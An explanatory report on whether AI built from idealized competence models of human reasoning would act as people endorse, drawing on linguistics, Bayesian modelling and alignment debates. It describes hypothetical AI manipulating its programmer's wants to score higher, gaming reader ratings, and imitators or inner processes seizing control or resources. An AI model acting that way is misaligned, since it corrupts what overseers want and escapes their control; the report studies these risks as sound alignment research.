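# Does an AI built on an idealized model of human reasoning act as people would endorse?

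## What is a competence model of human reasoning?

A competence model is a formal description of the knowledge or procedure behind a human ability. It leaves out the slips and the limits of memory, time and attention that affect how people use the ability. Linguists have built such models of language, and psychologists have built them of planning and of learning from evidence. Some researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to get artificial intelligence to act as people want, have hoped to use these models. An AI that ran an idealized model of human reasoning might act for the reasons an idealized human would have, and so do things that people approve of. Whether people would approve depends largely on what the models describe.

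### Competence and performance

The term comes from linguistics. In *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965), Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, a speaker's knowledge of a language, from performance, the use of that language in actual situations. In ordinary talk, people who know their language still make false starts, break its rules and change plan mid-sentence. Chomsky therefore made linguistic theory about an imaginary "ideal speaker-listener" who lives in a perfectly uniform speech community, knows its language perfectly, and never runs out of memory, loses attention or misapplies a rule. Only this person's performance would directly reflect competence. Linguists studying real speakers have to infer the rules from imperfect speech, and Chomsky points out that children learning to talk face the same problem.

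A grammar in this sense pairs each sentence with a structure. It doesn't specify how a speaker finds that structure, or how fast, and Chomsky complained that readers kept mistaking it for a model of the speaker. Most of the rules lie far below awareness, and a speaker's account of them may be wrong, so the linguist tries to describe what speakers know rather than what they would report. A person could therefore have a competence model all their life without ever getting the chance to approve or disapprove of it.

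Chomsky held that a proposed grammar has to agree with native speakers' intuitions in a large number of clear cases. But an intuition that a sentence is well formed is a judgement about the language, and people can judge a sentence well formed even if they would never want to say it.

David Marr, who worked on vision at MIT, gave the distinction a more general form. In *The Philosophy and the Approach* (Marr, 1982), he argued that fully understanding any information-processing device requires understanding it at three levels, which he explained with a supermarket cash register. The top level is what the device computes and why. The register does addition. The middle level is how the device does this, which includes a way of representing numbers, such as Arabic numerals, and an algorithm that works on them, such as adding the units first and carrying. The bottom level is the hardware. A child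 who adds from right to left may be following the same algorithm as the register, but in nervous tissue instead of wires and transistors. The levels constrain each other only loosely. Marr's example was a working tic-tac-toe machine that two programmers had built out of Tinkertoys, a wooden construction set.

Marr put Chomsky's grammar at the top level, and treated the difference between "what" and "how" as roughly the difference between competence and performance. The match is only rough because Chomsky's "performance" also includes things like stopping in the middle of a sentence, which are not part of any parsing algorithm. An idealized procedure, such as a search with unlimited time, belongs partly to the second level, but it is still a competence model because it leaves out the same human limits that the grammar does.

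Marr's top level includes why a system computes what it does. He derives a register's use of addition, rather than, for instance, multiplication, from conditions that shoppers find appropriate. Buying nothing should cost nothing. The order in which the goods reach the cashier should not change the total, and neither should sorting them into two piles and paying for each. Returning an item for a refund should bring the spending on it back to zero. The case for the model in this example therefore rests on rules that its users already accept. This isn't guaranteed for other models. The same chapter uses equations to describe how a housefly's visual system steers it towards other flies, and the fly's approval is irrelevant to that model.

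### A grammar, a search and a rule for belief

A generative grammar is an explicit set of rules that assigns a structure to every sentence of a language. A finite set of rules can cover infinitely many sentences because some rules can apply to their own output. For example, English lets a speaker attach a clause beginning with "that" to a noun, as in "the cat that caught the rat". "Rat" is also a noun, so the speaker can extend the phrase to "the cat that caught the rat that stole the cheese". No rule of English limits how many times this can be repeated, so the grammar covers sentences too long for anyone to finish. The idealization mainly leaves out the limits of memory, so the grammar also covers quite short sentences whose nested clauses listeners cannot untangle.

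Psychologists usually model planning as a search through a tree. Each branching point is a situation, each branch is an action, and a path through the tree is one way that things might go. An ideal planner follows every path to its end, rates each outcome, and takes the first step of the best path. This is hopeless for people because there are too many paths. *Looking deeper into the algorithms underlying human planning* (Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues, 2026) gives the number as K^N for K options at each of N steps. Thirty options over six steps already make 729 million paths. People cope by dropping unpromising branches early and by not looking very far ahead. The paper also notes that AI planning programs do not have to keep within the limits of a human mind, and that their designers can build them purely for performance on the task.

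For the revising of beliefs the standard idealization is Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability. Let H be a hypothesis and E a piece of evidence. Then

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

In words, the probability of the hypothesis given the evidence equals the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, times the hypothesis's probability beforehand, divided by the overall probability of the evidence. Suppose that one shop bill in a hundred contains an error, and that a checking program flags 90% of the wrong bills and 5% of the right ones. The chance that a flagged bill is wrong is 0.9 × 0.01 divided by (0.9 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.99), or about 15%, which is lower than many people would guess. In *Language Is Not All You Need*, Tenenbaum (2026) describes a research programme that treats human thinking as inference of this kind, and credits it with quantitative models of causal reasoning,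 language learning, intuitive physics and moral judgement, among others. Tenenbaum has spent twenty-five years building such models, so this is an insider's assessment. The inference in these models only approximates the exact rule, which is the idealization.

Beliefs alone don't settle what to do. The usual companion to Bayes' rule is the principle of maximizing expected utility, where the expected utility of an action a is

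EU(a) = Σ P(s | a) × U(s), summed over the possible outcomes s

Here U(s) is a number for how much the agent wants outcome s. For each action, an ideal agent multiplies the probability of each possible outcome by how much it wants that outcome, adds up the products, and then chooses the action with the highest total. If a wrong bill overcharges the shopper by $10, and rechecking a bill is a bother the shopper values at $1, then rechecking the flagged bill saves about $1.54 on average. That is more than $1, so an ideal shopper who cares only about money and bother rechecks it. The result depends on what the shopper cares about. Probability theory does not supply U, so the theorist has to ask the person, infer it from behaviour, or assume it.

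### Adding a column of figures

Addition is one of the easiest cases for an idealized model. Suppose someone adds 47, 38, 25, 69 and 14 and writes 183. The correct total is 193. The units add up to 33, so the person should have carried 3 to the tens column but carried 2 instead.

Slips of this sort are common even among people who plainly know how to add. Neth and Payne (2025), in *Decade effects in mental addition*, had twenty-one Cardiff undergraduates add lists of single digits in their heads and type in the result. On lists of four to six digits, the students got between 5% and 23% wrong at the first attempt, depending on the kind of list. On lists of eight to twelve digits the range was 20% to 29%. (The longer lists also showed two digits at a time instead of one, so length may not account for the whole rise.)

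The students' errors were related to round numbers. Among the short lists, the students did best when the running total landed exactly on a round number twice, with 5% wrong, and worst when it never did, with 23% wrong. On average, they were also faster at steps like 15 + 5 than at steps like 15 + 4, although the second adds less. Round numbers are special because of base-ten numerals, not the mathematics of addition, so the effect belongs to Marr's second level, representations and algorithms. A competence model of adding leaves it out, along with the forgotten totals and the typing errors.

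Miller and Chomsky (1963), in *Finitary Models of Language Users*, give a good reason to credit these students with addition rather than some odd function that agrees with addition about four times in five. Imagine two devices that get exactly the same sums right. The first stores the rules of arithmetic but has too little working space for harder sums. An engineer designed the second to do only the sums the first gets right. If both are given extra memory, the first begins to get harder sums right with no further instruction, while the second needs a redesign. People resemble the first device, since a pencil and paper improve their sums at once without another arithmetic lesson. So "this person knows addition" is a claim about what happens when a limit is lifted, and we can check it.

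The same check separates slips from wrong rules. When subtracting, some children always take the smaller digit from the larger, even when the smaller one is on top. More paper doesn't help them, because they are accurately following a procedure that isn't subtraction. A model in which they know how to subtract but make errors because of poor memory would be false.

When the owner of the envelope sees the correct total, they recheck the column, find the missed carry, and accept 193 without regretting 183. They accept it easily because they wanted the correct total, the wrong answer didn't reflect anything else they cared about, and the steps are short enough for them to check themselves.

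That last point matters because people will also accept a wrong answer from a machine. LaCour, Cantú and Davis (2019), in *When calculators lie*, gave students an on-screen calculator that secretly added 15% to some of its results. For 1994 minus 1942 it showed 60 instead of 52. Of the 94 students who used it on that problem, 20 rechecked or overrode the figure. On a harder problem, 6,766 divided by 12, only 8 of 109 did. When the researchers later offered an incentive for good performance and made the calculator's errors larger, accuracy across the problems went up but suspicion did not. Most of these students accepted the machine's answer in the sense that they let it stand, but it would be strange to say that they approved of 60 as the difference between 1994 and 1942, because they hadn't considered it.

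### Doing, idealizing and endorsing

Endorsement is a person's approval of a behaviour or a rule after considering it. People can do things they don't endorse, and a theorist can correctly predict that they would do such things. In the example of adding a column of figures, the difference between prediction and endorsement matters little, because the answer the model predicts the adder would give without limits and the answer the adder endorses are both 193. The adder also writes 193 on a good day, but writes 183 on a bad one.

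A competence model can differ from what people would endorse if it assumes the wrong goal. Suppose six friends split a dinner bill evenly, though some had steak and some had soup. A theorist might model them as trying to work out what each person owes, and explain the even split as laziness about arithmetic. On that model, if they had no such limits, each would pay for exactly what they ate. But the friends may have thought about it and prefer the even split, because itemizing a dinner among friends is unpleasant. In that case, the theorist has the wrong goal, even though the calculation is correct. Rational analysis always carries this risk, because it explains a behaviour as the best way to reach an assumed goal.

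The idealization can also keep behaviour that the person doesn't endorse. Suppose a smoker plans the day's errands so as to pass the one shop that sells their brand, at the hour when it is quiet, but wishes they didn't do this. A search model fits this behaviour very well, and the behaviour contains no mistakes for the idealization to remove.

For this report's question, an AI built on such a model has to be judged by what people would endorse, not by what they do or what the model prescribes. If the standard were what people do, a faithful AI would have to write 183 on the envelope. If the standard were what the model prescribes, any AI that ran the model correctly would pass, whatever the model was, even if the friends at dinner objected to an itemized bill.

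What people endorse can change with how much they know and how long they think. If speakers can be wrong about the rules of their own language, people can presumably be wrong about why they approve of something. They can also endorse a rule and reject its conclusions. Someone may agree with every step in the derivation of Bayes' rule and still refuse to believe that a flagged bill is probably fine. They then have to give something up, and it isn't obvious beforehand that it should be the refusal. In this case it surely should be, because a tally of past bills would settle the question. Where no such tally exists, the person's considered judgement may be most of the evidence available.

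## Why might an AI built on such a model be expected to act as people want?

In early 2017, Jessica Taylor gave a compact statement of the hope that such an AI would act as people want. Taylor worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the theory of safe AI, and was trying to explain why MIRI and Paul Christiano, then at OpenAI, had chosen different research. MIRI favoured "principled" AI, built from theories like Bayesian probability. Christiano wanted ways to align "messy" AI, whose reasoning comes from training rather than step-by-step design. Taylor listed the intuitions on both sides and found all of them at least somewhat compelling, so Taylor was describing the hope more than arguing for it.

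### From how thinking feels to an algorithm

The MIRI work on the list starts from a way of dealing with confusion. When a question about the mind seems hopeless, it can help to ask what mental procedure would produce the confusion. Free will is an example, since people feel that they could take either of two options. A procedure that compares options has to treat both as open until it finishes, so anyone whose brain runs such a procedure might feel this way.

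Taylor's idea was to do the same for intelligence in general. Researchers would notice how thinking feels from the inside and distil this into an idealized algorithm. If an AI approximated that algorithm, they could explain whatever it did by saying that it chose the action for the same reason an "idealized human" would have. On the MIRI view, it would be odd to feel confident that the AI was aligned without an explanation like this, because it is hard to think what else the confidence could be based on.

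The example Taylor gave was minimax, a method for games in which one player's gain is the other's loss. If u(a, b) is the result for me when I make move a and my opponent replies with b, then minimax picks the move that achieves

max over a of [ min over b of u(a, b) ]

Suppose a chess program playing White looks one move and one reply ahead and counts only captured pieces, with a pawn worth 1 and a queen worth 9. White can either take a pawn with the queen or castle. If White takes the pawn, Black can take the queen, which leaves White 8 points down, or miss the chance, which leaves White 1 point up. If White castles, Black can keep the material level or blunder a pawn. Minimax scores each move by the worst result for White that Black's reply can produce. That is −8 for taking the pawn and 0 for castling, so the program castles. A human player who castled here might explain that taking the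 pawn would have lost the queen, and the same explanation is true of the program.

People don't play whole games of chess like this, and when a reader asked about the idea, Taylor agreed that it depends substantially on the word "idealized". Minimax also assumes that Black will find the best reply, whereas a person playing a beginner might gamble on the pawn. As with expected utility, the scores have to come from outside the method, here from a convention about what pieces are worth.

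Even a program that relies on search can contain reasoning that nobody wrote. AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, searches a tree of moves in a way its designers understand, but it uses a trained neural network to suggest moves. Taylor used AlphaGo to distinguish reasoning that designers understand from reasoning that training has put inside a component. The account based on an idealized human applies to AlphaGo's search, but not to whatever the network does.

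Taylor proposed that designers of an AI that assists people imagine what they would think through if they were assisting aliens. The AI would then be a model of a conscientious helper rather than the person being helped. Someone helping aliens couldn't assume that the aliens like warm rooms or hate being alone. The helper would have to find out, and would probably be careful about anything irreversible in the meantime. But the designers would still be relying on their own idea of good help.

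Rice and Manheim (2022), in *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path*, describe a more demanding version of the hope, which they call precise specification. Here, researchers find a theory of rationality exact enough to build an agent from the ground up, so that its operators have a good idea of how it reasons. One well-understood AI would be enough, so the theory doesn't have to explain every possible AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who also worked at MIRI, had written in 2006 that success in AI would take enough mastery to build "a complete working rationalist out of toothpicks and rubber bands". However, a theory of rationality need not describe humans at all. Taylor's approach brings in human competence by starting from how thinking feels from the inside.

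### A fixed question

In 2008, Yudkowsky proposed an account of morality on which people's values are themselves something like a calculation, so an idealized model of human reasoning might capture them too. Recognizable reasoning alone isn't enough to make an AI act as people want, since a con artist's reasoning is also recognizable.

Yudkowsky thinks that moral judgement is often like multiplication, in that people already have all the information and only need time to reach the answer. Someone who sees a rectangle of 19 by 103 pebbles can go home and work out that there are 1,957. Similarly, someone may see a slave being whipped and think nothing of it, then at home imagine being in the slave's place and conclude that slavery is wrong.

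Suppose a cosmic ray makes a calculator show a wrong answer, 1,959. The calculator still obeys every law of physics. Its answer is wrong only compared with the multiplication its user had in mind, which no physical device, including the user's brain, carries out infallibly. Yudkowsky called morality an "abstracted idealized dynamic" in this sense. Brains carry it out imperfectly, it goes on unfolding as people think and argue, and people can look back at an earlier judgement and see that it was wrong. This is very close to Chomsky's distinction between competence and performance, applied to right and wrong.

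In *Morality as Fixed Computation*, Yudkowsky (2008) explains why this should matter to anyone building an AI. He describes an AI instructed to "Do what I want", which scores the world by how strongly its programmer wants something and how much of it there is. Twenty units of something the programmer weakly wants score 20, while thirty units of something the programmer strongly wants score 60. If what the programmer wants now is hard to get, the AI can score higher by making the programmer strongly want iron atoms and then supplying them. A rule against altering the programmer doesn't fix this, because talking to people alters them, so the rule would prevent the AI from speaking.

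Yudkowsky explains the fault by comparing two calculators. When someone presses 2 + 3, the first works out the sum. The second works out what it is about to display, so any answer it displays is correct. He likens the faulty AI to the second calculator and people's moral thinking to ordinary addition. A person who asks what they should do is asking something like how to keep their friends from getting hurt, how everyone can have more fun, and perhaps a thousand other things. They can't write the whole question down, so they would want the AI to work out the question from their minds and answer it.

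If an AI can win people's endorsement by changing the people, their endorsement counts in its favour only when the AI didn't get it that way.

The comparison with arithmetic fails in an important way. Anyone who distrusts their calculators can lay out 103 rows of 19 pebbles and count them. But as one of Yudkowsky's readers objected, a person checking a moral judgement has nothing like the pebbles to count and can only compare it with other moral judgements.

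### Three premises

Neither Taylor nor Yudkowsky laid the argument out in steps, but a reconstruction needs three premises:

1. Facts about people fix one competence model of their reasoning.
2. The goal in that model is what the person wants.
3. Running the model without the person's limits keeps the person's endorsement.

If all three of these are true, an AI that runs the model will pursue what the person wants, in a way the person approves of after thinking about it. All three seem to hold for the person adding a column of figures, who knows addition, wanted the correct total and accepts 193 when they see it.

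The premise that there is one model is the most theoretical of the three. Yudkowsky's critics doubted it at once, arguing that the physical facts about a brain may fit several idealized processes. Testing the premise means checking whether facts about a person determine which competence model is theirs.

The premise about the goal fails for the friends who prefer to split the dinner bill evenly, and it can fail even when the model predicts well. A parent who leaves pieces undefended and misses easy wins in a chess game with a six-year-old plays just like someone who wants to win but sees only one move ahead. An AI that tried to win with a deeper search would beat the child every time, although the parent wanted the child to enjoy the game. Taylor acknowledged this gap, pointing out that even reasoning which designers fully understand still has to aim at the right objective. Christiano's side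 of the disagreement included a more radical doubt, that people may not yet have a single consistent set of goals, though they might arrive at one after long reflection. In that case, the model would have no finished set of goals to contain.

This premise depends partly on whether a rational analysis of a behaviour shows what the reasoner wants, and on whether search without limits preserves what human planners care about. If models that include people's limits recover their goals better than idealized models do, that would suggest the idealization had been getting the goals wrong.

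Tic-tac-toe is a case where the premise about limits looks doubtful. Children want to win at it. An adult can more or less run minimax on the whole game and finds that good play always ends in a draw. The adult agrees with every move minimax picks, but usually no longer wants to play. A defender of the premise can reply that the goal was always fun, so the model had the wrong goal. That may be right, but if every such failure counts as a mistake about the goal, nobody can be sure they have the right goal until they have seen what happens without the limits.

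The tests of this premise are the most varied. They cover whether speakers accept every sentence an idealized grammar allows, whether people want reasoning to follow Bayes' rule everywhere, whether they accept the idealized answer after thinking about it, and whether they would keep their values without the limits on their reasoning.

### Is good reasoning too messy to write down?

One argument on Christiano's side of Taylor's list was that the project might never produce a working model, because reasoning well may be as messy as biology. Biology has a few grand principles, such as evolution, and an enormous amount of detail that follows no simple rule. AI researchers have often tried to work out how people do something at an idealized level and then program it, and the results have not always been the most capable systems. The success of deep learning suggested that AI usually does better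 when it learns its rules of reasoning than when a programmer supplies them. This evidence is much stronger now than in 2017, because today's leading language models learned to reason through training.

Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, expected that people could build highly capable AI without understanding good reasoning. He worried that such systems would be much harder to align, since the reasoning that mattered would happen in a black box. So the record of deep learning, though good evidence about how to make AI capable, is weaker evidence about how to make it trustworthy.

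If an AI built from an idealized model is far less capable than a trained one, most people will use the trained one, which counts against the plan in practice. Christiano therefore hoped to take whatever technique was producing powerful AI and find an aligned version of it at little extra cost. Taylor came to agree that "messy or principled" was probably a false choice, and guessed that the real disagreement was over whether to adapt the algorithms everyone else was using or invent new ones.

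### Copying what people do

An AI could also do what a person would do, without relying on a theory of human reasoning. Arbital's *Against mimicry*, an essay from Christiano's blog, calls such an AI a "copycat". It predicts its user's next action and takes it. Its great advantage is that it should never do anything the user wouldn't do. We don't need a theory of values to see that a copycat of an ordinary person won't try to take over the world.

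Christiano nonetheless thinks the idea has a serious flaw when the machine can't copy the person exactly. Suppose a human stacks some blocks in 3 seconds on 95% of attempts and knocks the pile over on the other 5%. A robot needs 10 seconds to stack the blocks, but can knock them over just as the human does. If the robot stacks slowly, it never matches anything the human does, but if it always fails, it matches the human's behaviour 5% of the time, so the closest mimic is a robot that always fails. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one pattern of behaviour is from another, gives the same result. It is log₂(1/0.05), or about 4.3 bits, for the robot that always fails, and infinite for a robot that ever stacks the blocks slowly, because the human never does that.

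The human wants a slow, successful stack. An observer can see this only by knowing that the human was trying to stack the blocks and that the collapses were mistakes, which is what a competence model describes. Christiano suggests two repairs. The robot could infer the goal from the human's behaviour and pursue it, or it could maximize a person's ratings of its attempts. Inferring the goal again assumes that the goal in the model is what the person wants, while using ratings relies on the rater's approval.

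Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, make a stronger case for imitation, but on a narrower question. They argue that an advanced AI trained to imitate humans would probably not cause human extinction. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few people would let everyone die if they did. An AI that took control and let humanity die out would therefore be imitating people very badly, which an advanced imitator should not do.

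In a comment on *Imitation learning is probably existentially safe*, a forum post with the same title, a reader objected that people may have failed to take over the world because they couldn't, and not because they didn't want to. This damages the part of the argument about control, since nobody has data on what a person would do with that much power. The point that few people would accept extinction survives it. (The reader also thought imitation was likely to be safe, out of doubt that it would produce anything so powerful.)

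Cohen and Hutter also respond to Yudkowsky's argument that very good imitation would need a goal-directed process inside the AI to decide what to think about, and that this process might seize resources to predict better. They reply that such a process would only ever have observed its choices affecting the computation it was part of. The simplest model it could form of its choices' effects would leave out the outside world, so it would have no reason to seek any effect there.

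Avoiding extinction is a much lower standard than acting as people would endorse. For example, a smoker might plan errands around the cigarette shop but wish they didn't. An AI that faithfully imitated this smoker would plan errands the same way.

### Copying the brain

Whole brain emulation would copy the machinery that produces the behaviour. In the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* (2026), Max Schons, who led a recent report on the field, contrasts emulation with language models, which reproduce some human behaviour without processing information as a brain does. An emulation is meant to act for the same reasons as a real brain. Taylor hopes for something similar, but Taylor's AI would share the reasons of an idealized human, not those of a particular human who can get tired. When adding the column of figures, a copycat might write 183 without having forgotten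 any carry, whereas an emulation would write 183 because it forgot the carry, and could presumably go back and find it.

Emulation avoids the problem of choosing one idealized model because it doesn't idealize, but nobody can do it yet. The human brain has 86 billion neurons, and the Allen Institute expects an emulation of it to be a few decades away, compared with three to eight years for a fruit fly or a larval zebrafish. *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (Mineault, 2026) examines a popular video in which a simulated fly appears to play a rhythm game. The simulation used a real map of a fly's nervous system, but its maker had overtrained it on one song. It couldn't play others and made little use of its visual input. The simulation had the right wiring and produced the right behaviour, but not for the reasons a fly would have.

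Smaller errors could matter in a human emulation. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* (2026) raises the possibility that a copy with slightly wrong rules for how its connections change would resemble someone after long use of a drug. The copy would be recognizably the same person, but its learning, emotions and personality would be different.

Even a perfect copy of a person might go on to do things their earlier self would not endorse. According to *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, an emulated person would in a sense be a mostly aligned AI, but would also be extremely powerful, cut off from the rest of humanity, and able to modify their own mind. They would think much faster than before and could rewrite their own memory, so they would no longer have the limits they had as a biological person.

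## Do speakers accept everything an idealized grammar allows?

English speakers reject some sentences that linguists' grammars of English allow. The best-known examples put one clause in the middle of another, which linguists call centre embedding. These sentences are a good test of the premise that people will still endorse what a model of them produces when it lacks their limits, because almost everyone agrees on which limit the grammar leaves out.

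### Clauses inside clauses

Three rules are enough to build these sentences:

sentence → noun phrase + verb

noun phrase → *the* + noun

noun phrase → *the* + noun + *that* + noun phrase + verb

The last rule is recursive, since it makes a noun phrase out of a smaller one. Without it, the rules give "The cheese vanished". Using it once gives a sentence of depth one, "The cheese that the rat stole vanished". "The rat" is also a noun phrase, so the rule can expand it into "the rat that the cat caught", which gives depth two: "The cheese that the rat that the cat caught stole vanished". Expanding "the cat" the same way gives depth three: "The cheese that the rat that the cat that the dog chased caught stole vanished".

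The last sentence has a definite meaning. Its first noun goes with its last verb, its second noun with the second-last verb, and so on. It means that the dog chased the cat, the cat caught the rat, the rat stole the cheese, and the cheese vanished. Since the grammar doesn't limit how often a speaker can use the recursive rule, it allows depth three as well as depth one.

Most people give up on the sentence of depth three, and many are already lost at depth two. "The dog chased the cat that caught the rat that stole the cheese that vanished" describes the same events with the same number of clauses, but it is easy because the reader can finish with each verb before the next clause starts. In the nested version, the reader has to remember four nouns before reaching any of their verbs.

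In 1963, Chomsky and Miller discussed a sentence with two levels of embedding, "The rat the cat the dog chased killed ate the malt". Hardt (2025), in *Sparks of Pure Competence in LLMs*, quotes their verdict that it is "surely confusing and improbable but it is perfectly grammatical". They distinguished grammatical sentences, which the rules of the language generate, from acceptable ones, which speakers find all right when they meet them. Linguists can measure only acceptability directly, by asking people, and must infer grammaticality from the answers. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) sets out the prevailing view that acceptability depends partly on grammaticality and partly on things like whether the sentence is plausible, true or easy to picture.

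### Is it memory or English?

If speakers reject deep nesting only because they run out of memory, they should have the same trouble in tasks that have nothing to do with grammar. In 1964, George Miller and Stephen Isard compared people's memory for nested sentences with their memory for easier, right-branching ones. *Sentence comprehension and memory for embedded structure* (Larkin and Burns, 1977) reports that they found a sharp drop once a sentence had more than one embedded clause. But that comparison can't separate the effects of memory and grammar, because the two kinds of sentence differ in both.

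Larkin and Burns therefore tested whether people could do the matching that a nested sentence requires when no grammar was involved. They tested seventy-nine students at the University of Maryland in separate groups. Some students heard a list of digits and had to pair the first with the last, the second with the second-last, and so on. Others did this with a list of nouns followed by verbs. Another group heard real nested sentences and broke them up into simple ones. The table gives the average number of pairs that students matched correctly.

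| Embedded clauses | Pairs to match | Digits | Nouns and verbs | Whole sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.89 | 1.75 | 1.69 |
| 2 | 3 | 2.26 | 1.47 | 1.25 |
| 3 | 4 | 1.82 | 1.13 | 1.09 |
| 4 | 5 | 1.48 | 1.05 | 1.04 |

Someone who remembered every item but paired them at random would average one correct pair at any length, since each of n items has a 1 in n chance of getting its partner. At depth three, students who heard whole sentences did barely better than guessing. They also did about as badly as students who had only lists of words, so the grammar of the sentences seems to have added little difficulty. But the sentences gave unusually few clues from meaning. Larkin and Burns chose nouns and verbs that mostly made sense in any combination, whereas a listener who hears about a cat, a rat and some cheese can guess who stole what.

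The difficulty also behaves like a memory problem. *Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition* (2025) points out that it grows with each level instead of starting at a fixed depth, and that it eases when the innermost noun is a pronoun. If English had a rule against depth two, we would expect it to apply to pronouns as well.

A listener can understand a doubly nested sentence without noticing the nesting. In *From central embedding to empirical linguistics*, Sampson (1996) recalls telling a seminar that people don't produce multiple centre embeddings and couldn't easily interpret them if they did. Anne De Roeck asked whether "sentences that people you know produce are easier to understand". Sampson was well into an answer before realizing from De Roeck's expression that the question was itself a doubly nested sentence.

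Sampson then began looking for them in print, and found them in a tabloid newspaper, a children's adventure story and a Latin inscription of 1693 on a marble tablet in Pisa, where the nesting cannot have been a slip of the pen. During one month of ordinary reading, Sampson noticed seven, or about one in every 250,000 to 500,000 words. These examples are hard to reconcile with the view of some linguists that such sentences never occur and that the limit of one level is a firm rule of language.

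Still, such sentences are rare, and their depth is limited. Karlsson (2007), in *Constraints on multiple center-embedding of clauses*, analysed 119 genuine examples from seven European languages and found that nesting never went deeper than three in writing and that multiple embedding was practically absent in speech. Karlsson found no natural case of the pattern in the sentence about the rat and the malt, where each noun is the object of the clause that follows it. De Roeck's question has that pattern, but it was composed as a trap. Karlsson concludes that unlimited nesting is not a central feature of language in use, and traces multiple nesting to the rise of written language. The limit seems to be specific to nesting in the middle, since Blasi, Cotterell and colleagues (2019), in *On the Distribution of Deep Clausal Embeddings*, found no hard limit on the depth of clauses in general in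 written texts from 17 languages.

A corpus can't show whether writers avoid deep nesting because of a rule or because they or their readers would get lost. The evidence from digits and pronouns makes memory the better explanation. But then "English allows deep nesting" is a claim about what speakers would accept if they had more memory than the students in the experiments had.

### The missing verb

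Speakers also accept sentences that the grammar forbids. The sentence "The patient who the nurse who the clinic had hired admitted met Jack" is grammatical. The clinic hired the nurse, the nurse admitted the patient, and the patient met Jack. Without "admitted", the sentence is ungrammatical because the nurse has no verb, but many readers don't notice.

Edward Gibson and James Thomas tested this in a questionnaire published in 1999. They took doubly nested sentences and removed the first, middle or last of the three verb phrases. According to Huang and Phillips in *When missing NPs make double center-embedding sentences acceptable*, readers rated the versions without the middle verb phrase above those without the first or last, and not significantly below the complete sentences. Vasishth, Suckow and colleagues (2010) report that when Morten Christiansen and Maryellen MacDonald showed people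 the sentences one word at a time, so that they couldn't look back, people preferred the ungrammatical version without the middle verb phrase to the complete one.

Gibson and Thomas proposed that each noun makes the reader expect a verb, and that under a heavy load the reader drops the expectation that is hardest to hold in memory, which is the middle noun's. According to *Noisy memory encoding explains negative polarity illusions* (2026), the best current explanation, that readers work from an imperfect memory of the words so far, developed from theirs. Memory limits in general can't fully explain the illusion, however, because readers of comparable German and Dutch sentences don't show it. Those languages regularly put verbs at the end of embedded clauses, so their speakers may have had more practice at keeping track of expected verbs. Huang and Phillips doubt that practice explains the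 difference, because their simulation of such an account predicted no illusion in Mandarin, where they found one with a missing noun.

The illusion is a problem for using people's ratings as the standard for an AI. A system trained to produce whichever version readers rate higher could learn to leave out the verb. Presumably few of those readers would stand by their rating once asked what the nurse did, so the rating isn't an endorsement.

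### A machine that speaks from the bare grammar

A grammar specifies which sentences are allowed, and a nested sentence is as grammatical as a plain one. Producing speech also requires a way of choosing what to say, and the simplest is to apply the grammar's rules at random.

If the machine used the recursive rule for only one noun phrase in twenty, one sentence in 400 would have clauses nested at least two deep. With twenty-word sentences, that is one such sentence every 8,000 words, at least thirty times the rate at which Sampson noticed them. One sentence in 8,000 would reach depth three, which Karlsson found to be about the limit of what people write. Also, nothing in the machine would favor the easy sentence about the dog and the cat over the nested one about the cheese.

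Defenders of the idealization can say that this is harmless, because speakers can come to see that the nested sentence is well formed. Someone who accepts "the rat that the cat caught" as a noun phrase, and accepts that a noun phrase can go wherever "the rat" goes, has accepted every step on the way to depth three. Fodor (2013), in *Pronouncing and comprehending center-embedded sentences*, describes a quicker way to see this. "The woman the man the girl loved met died" is almost impossible to understand at first sight. But Fodor finds that a longer version, "The elderly Frenchwoman the man the girl loved met died last year in Maine", is quite natural when the speaker says "the man the girl loved met" as a single phrase. The chapter acknowledges that this finding rests largely on intuition, but readers can try it for themselves.

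Other forms of help are less effective. Craun and Freedle (1969), in *Observations With Self-Embedded Sentences Using Written Aids*, note that people in earlier studies typically rejected self-embedded sentences as ungrammatical and often couldn't recover their meaning. Larkin and Burns, summarizing later attempts to help, report that teaching people the structure didn't radically improve their understanding, though time to rehearse and written aids helped somewhat. Pencil and paper help people much more with addition than with these sentences.

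Even a complete success would show only that people endorse a judgement about the sentence. If you asked such a machine what happened to the cheese and it gave the answer of depth three, it could go through the derivation until you agreed that the answer was English. You would probably still ask for a simpler answer, because people mostly talk in order to be understood, and a listener who needs a derivation has not understood the sentence, however well formed it is.

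This makes speech different from adding a column of figures. A poor memory hinders the person adding, and removing that limit does no harm. In conversation, some of the limits are the listener's, and they remain when the speaker's are removed. If anything, a speaker with unlimited memory would be more likely to say things the listener can't follow.

The same people would probably be glad of a machine that *listened* without limits. A tenant with a badly drafted lease wants help keeping track of every nested clause. Hardt found that GPT-4, now an old model, could identify who did what in the innermost clause at depth three 90% of the time after seeing five worked examples. Nobody needs to object to that ability, since it doesn't strain anyone else's memory.

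So the premise about limits holds for understanding sentences but fails for producing them, at least when the model is only a grammar. The obvious repair is to give the machine the goal that speakers have, so that it chooses the sentence that its listener is most likely to understand among those that express what it means. It could then say, "The dog chased the cat that caught the rat." To choose this way, the machine needs a good model of how much a listener can hold in mind, which the linguist left out of the grammar. It doesn't need to have the same performance limits itself.

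### From grammar to justice

John Rawls applied the comparison with grammar to values in section 9 of *A Theory of Justice* (1971). Native speakers can tell well-formed sentences from bad ones without being able to state the rules, and linguists look for principles that draw the same distinctions. Rawls suggested that moral philosophy could start by describing people's sense of justice in the same way. The principles might be as far from everyday moral sayings as a theory of syntax is from the grammar people learn at school.

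Rawls also needed something like the distinction between competence and performance. He thought moral theory should work from "considered judgements", which people make when their moral capacities are least likely to be distorted. He set aside judgements that people make hesitantly, while upset or frightened, or when they stand to gain from the answer. These distortions correspond to a speaker's lapses of memory and attention.

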